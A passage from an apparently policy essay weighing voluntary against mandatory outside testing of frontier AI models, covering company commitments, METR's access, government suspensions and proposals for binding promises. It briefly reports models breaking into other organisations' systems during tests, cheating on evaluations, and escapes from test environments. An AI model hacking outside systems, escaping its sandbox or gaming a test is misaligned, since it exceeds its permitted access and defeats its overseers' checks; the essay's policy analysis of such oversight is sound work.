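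There seems to be no public case of a developer holding back a model because an evaluator with voluntary access objected. The two best-known interruptions of 2026 came from the government. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to selected users for two weeks, reportedly at the White House's request, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 under the June export-control order. An outside finding contributed to the Fable suspension, but it came from researchers at Amazon. CAISI's results are mostly secret, so private objections may well have changed other launches, but nobody can count such cases as evidence for voluntary testing until they are published.

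### Whether companies keep their promises

Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. These included internal and external security testing before release, partly by independent experts, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. FedScoop reported that 16 companies had signed up by August 2024.

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and gave credit for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

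These scores measure what companies disclose, so a company that guards its weights well but never mentions it would score zero for that commitment. Actual security may therefore be better than the scores indicate. But a company is under little pressure to keep a promise that outsiders can't check, and the low score on weights is at least evidence of that.

The promises of autumn 2026 have a mixed record so far. Within about five weeks, Anthropic gave METR the publishing rights Amodei had described, but it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports. The Indian Express reports that developers' existing contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which cites Reuters, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public data, although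 the researchers said the main conclusions remained. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for independent evaluation, broad access and protection from reprisals.

The White House Accord is harder to judge. A company could truthfully claim to have carried out the third layer whether it hired a friendly auditor or a demanding one. In early December AP still described the accord as voluntary, and Trump suggested a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety without naming members or explaining how it would work.

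### What consent makes easier

A voluntary arrangement can start as soon as two parties agree. In October, Anthropic and METR went from disputing contract terms to having six people in an office within about two weeks. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would give developers at least a year before they needed an IVO. Parties to a voluntary arrangement can also change its terms quickly when a new kind of model makes the old tests useless, and NIST says CAISI's agreements were drafted to allow that flexibility.

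Candour is probably a bigger advantage of voluntary access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists what Anthropic gave METR for an earlier review: five passages redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. If every answer could be used as evidence in a case with fines of $1 million a day, the company's lawyers would want to approve each one first, and some engineers would stop speculating about what might be wrong with their own safeguards, even though that speculation is often what an evaluator most needs to hear.

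Aviation shows that a legal system can include voluntary reporting alongside mandatory reporting. American airlines must report accidents, but pilots and controllers can also report their own mistakes confidentially to a NASA-run programme. The aviation regulator generally doesn't use those reports to punish them, except when the reports concern accidents or crimes.

Early voluntary work also helps lawmakers avoid writing a bad test into law. METR learned from evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol how much a score can change depending on how cheating is treated. A statute drafted a year earlier might have set a single threshold for that score. The two exercises on monitoring systems should also help whoever writes minimum requirements for internal use. Voluntary work helps less when the results stay secret, because legislators aren't allowed to read them.

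### What happens when consent runs out

A developer can withdraw consent when outside testing becomes inconvenient, which may be when the public most needs it. After its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic temporarily stopped external cyber evaluations of unreleased models. It later resumed them with new requirements for the outside organisations, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Stopping was sensible, since the tests had done harm. But the company alone decided when to stop and on what terms to restart, and it could have done the same to avoid a bad result.

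Developers also choose which outsiders get access and what they can examine. Even METR, which accepts no payment for its evaluations, depends on companies for access and computing credits, as its *Featured Research* acknowledges.

The companies that volunteer for testing are also unlikely to be a representative sample. Suppose four of five developers volunteer and the fifth declines because its safeguards are poor. If the fifth accounts for 60% of the total risk, voluntary testing covers 80% of the developers but only 40% of the risk. The Congressional Research Service similarly notes that Executive Order 14409 leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. A more careful company may lose sales to one that declined, which gives it a reason to decline next time.

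Hatheway's main objection is that reviewing a model without consequence is not meaningful oversight. This is a little too strong, because publicity is a consequence, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have fixed problems that outsiders found. But those fixes cost little. A company will usually close a security hole in a day without being forced to, since the hole threatens its own customers too. Waiting a month for the pathogen filter would cost the company $200 million, mostly for other people's benefit, and there is no public example yet of a company making a sacrifice like that under voluntary access.

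### Whether threats turn testing into licensing

Other critics think the American arrangements are too coercive. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the White House's evaluation process "a licensing system in disguise", and thezvi calls Executive Order 14409 a de facto licensing requirement. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance. But that statement applies only to that section, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing powers. Commerce therefore did not contradict the order when it halted Anthropic's models ten days later.

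Even a small threat of suspension would be enough to make most developers cooperate. If the company with the pathogen model earns $64 million a day from its leading model, a 19-day suspension would cost it about $1.2 billion. Lending the model to the government during the last month of the company's own testing might cost $5 million in staff time. Cooperating is then worthwhile if refusing would raise the probability of such a suspension by half a percentage point. Developers also have other reasons to cooperate. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer whom thezvi cites, expects that companies will have to take part if they want federal business.

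Cato concludes that companies that refuse these tests will probably face retaliation, but its evidence supports this less clearly. By Cato's own account, Anthropic claimed that it had worked with officials to test the model, and had received assurances that it was safe, before the government imposed export controls. This suggests that the government may halt a model even after the developer has cooperated, not that it punishes companies for refusing tests. The GPT-5.6 episode also doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

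A real licence would have protected Anthropic better. A licence holder can usually rely on the licence until an official revokes it for stated reasons, through a procedure that a court can review. A developer that completes the American tests gets no such assurance. The charge that the tests aren't fully voluntary seems right, but calling them "licensing" makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. Cato itself says the informal system is in some ways worse than a formal one, and wants Congress to replace it with a limited statutory system.

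De Mooy suggests that a review have a maximum length, after which the developer could release the model. The government would have to choose from a short list of outcomes, such as proceeding with conditions or a bounded delay, and give written reasons. To restrict a model for longer, it would have to name the legal power it was using. Under these rules, officials who disliked the pathogen model would have to invoke something like the FRONTIER Act's emergency power or allow its release. The automatic release carries the same risk as the deadline in OpenAI's blueprint, so here too the law should allow one extension for stated reasons.

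### Making promises binding once given

A middle course would let developers choose whether to make a promise but require them to keep any they make. California already does this with safety frameworks, and the European Commission can do it with a provider's commitments. The law could treat access the same way. A developer that announced an arrangement like METR's would have to file its terms with a regulator, and could end it only with six months' notice and not during an evaluation.

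A binding promise would help the evaluator of the pathogen model considerably, because the company could otherwise end the arrangement when the first bad results came in during the third week. The evaluator could finish its tests and publish the results on the agreed terms, and the company would decide about the release knowing that customers would soon read the finding. The company should still be able to pause a test that was doing harm, as Anthropic did, if it told the regulator why and resumed within a fixed time.

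The danger is that companies will promise less, because a cautious general counsel will advise against an invitation that is hard to withdraw. Lawmakers could respond by requiring a minimum of access from every large developer and making only the extra access voluntary. Before she introduced the FRONTIER Act, Trahan proposed a stricter combination in remarks that thezvi quotes. Companies would publish and comply with safety frameworks, while accredited private organisations would "embed within frontier labs" and call in federal and state enforcers when the companies fell short. Developers would still write many of the promises, but the organisations checking them would have a legal right to be on site.

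To keep the candour that makes voluntary access useful, Congress could copy the aviation programme and bar regulators from fining a company for a weakness it reported itself and fixed by an agreed date. The protection shouldn't cover a company that hid the problem or released the model anyway.

Congress could also start from the White House Accord, whose signatories accept that its measures might later become law. The third and fourth layers would be easy to turn into law, because anybody can check whether a company has an outside auditor and a board committee. The first layer, under which companies should ensure that their models don't hack or access other systems in unintended ways, would need rewriting. If that became an enforceable duty, every escape from a test environment could be a violation, however brief or harmless, even if the company had taken every reasonable precaution. Companies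 can comfortably accept this wording while it is unenforceable, but they would want a law to require only that they "take reasonable steps to" prevent such behavior.
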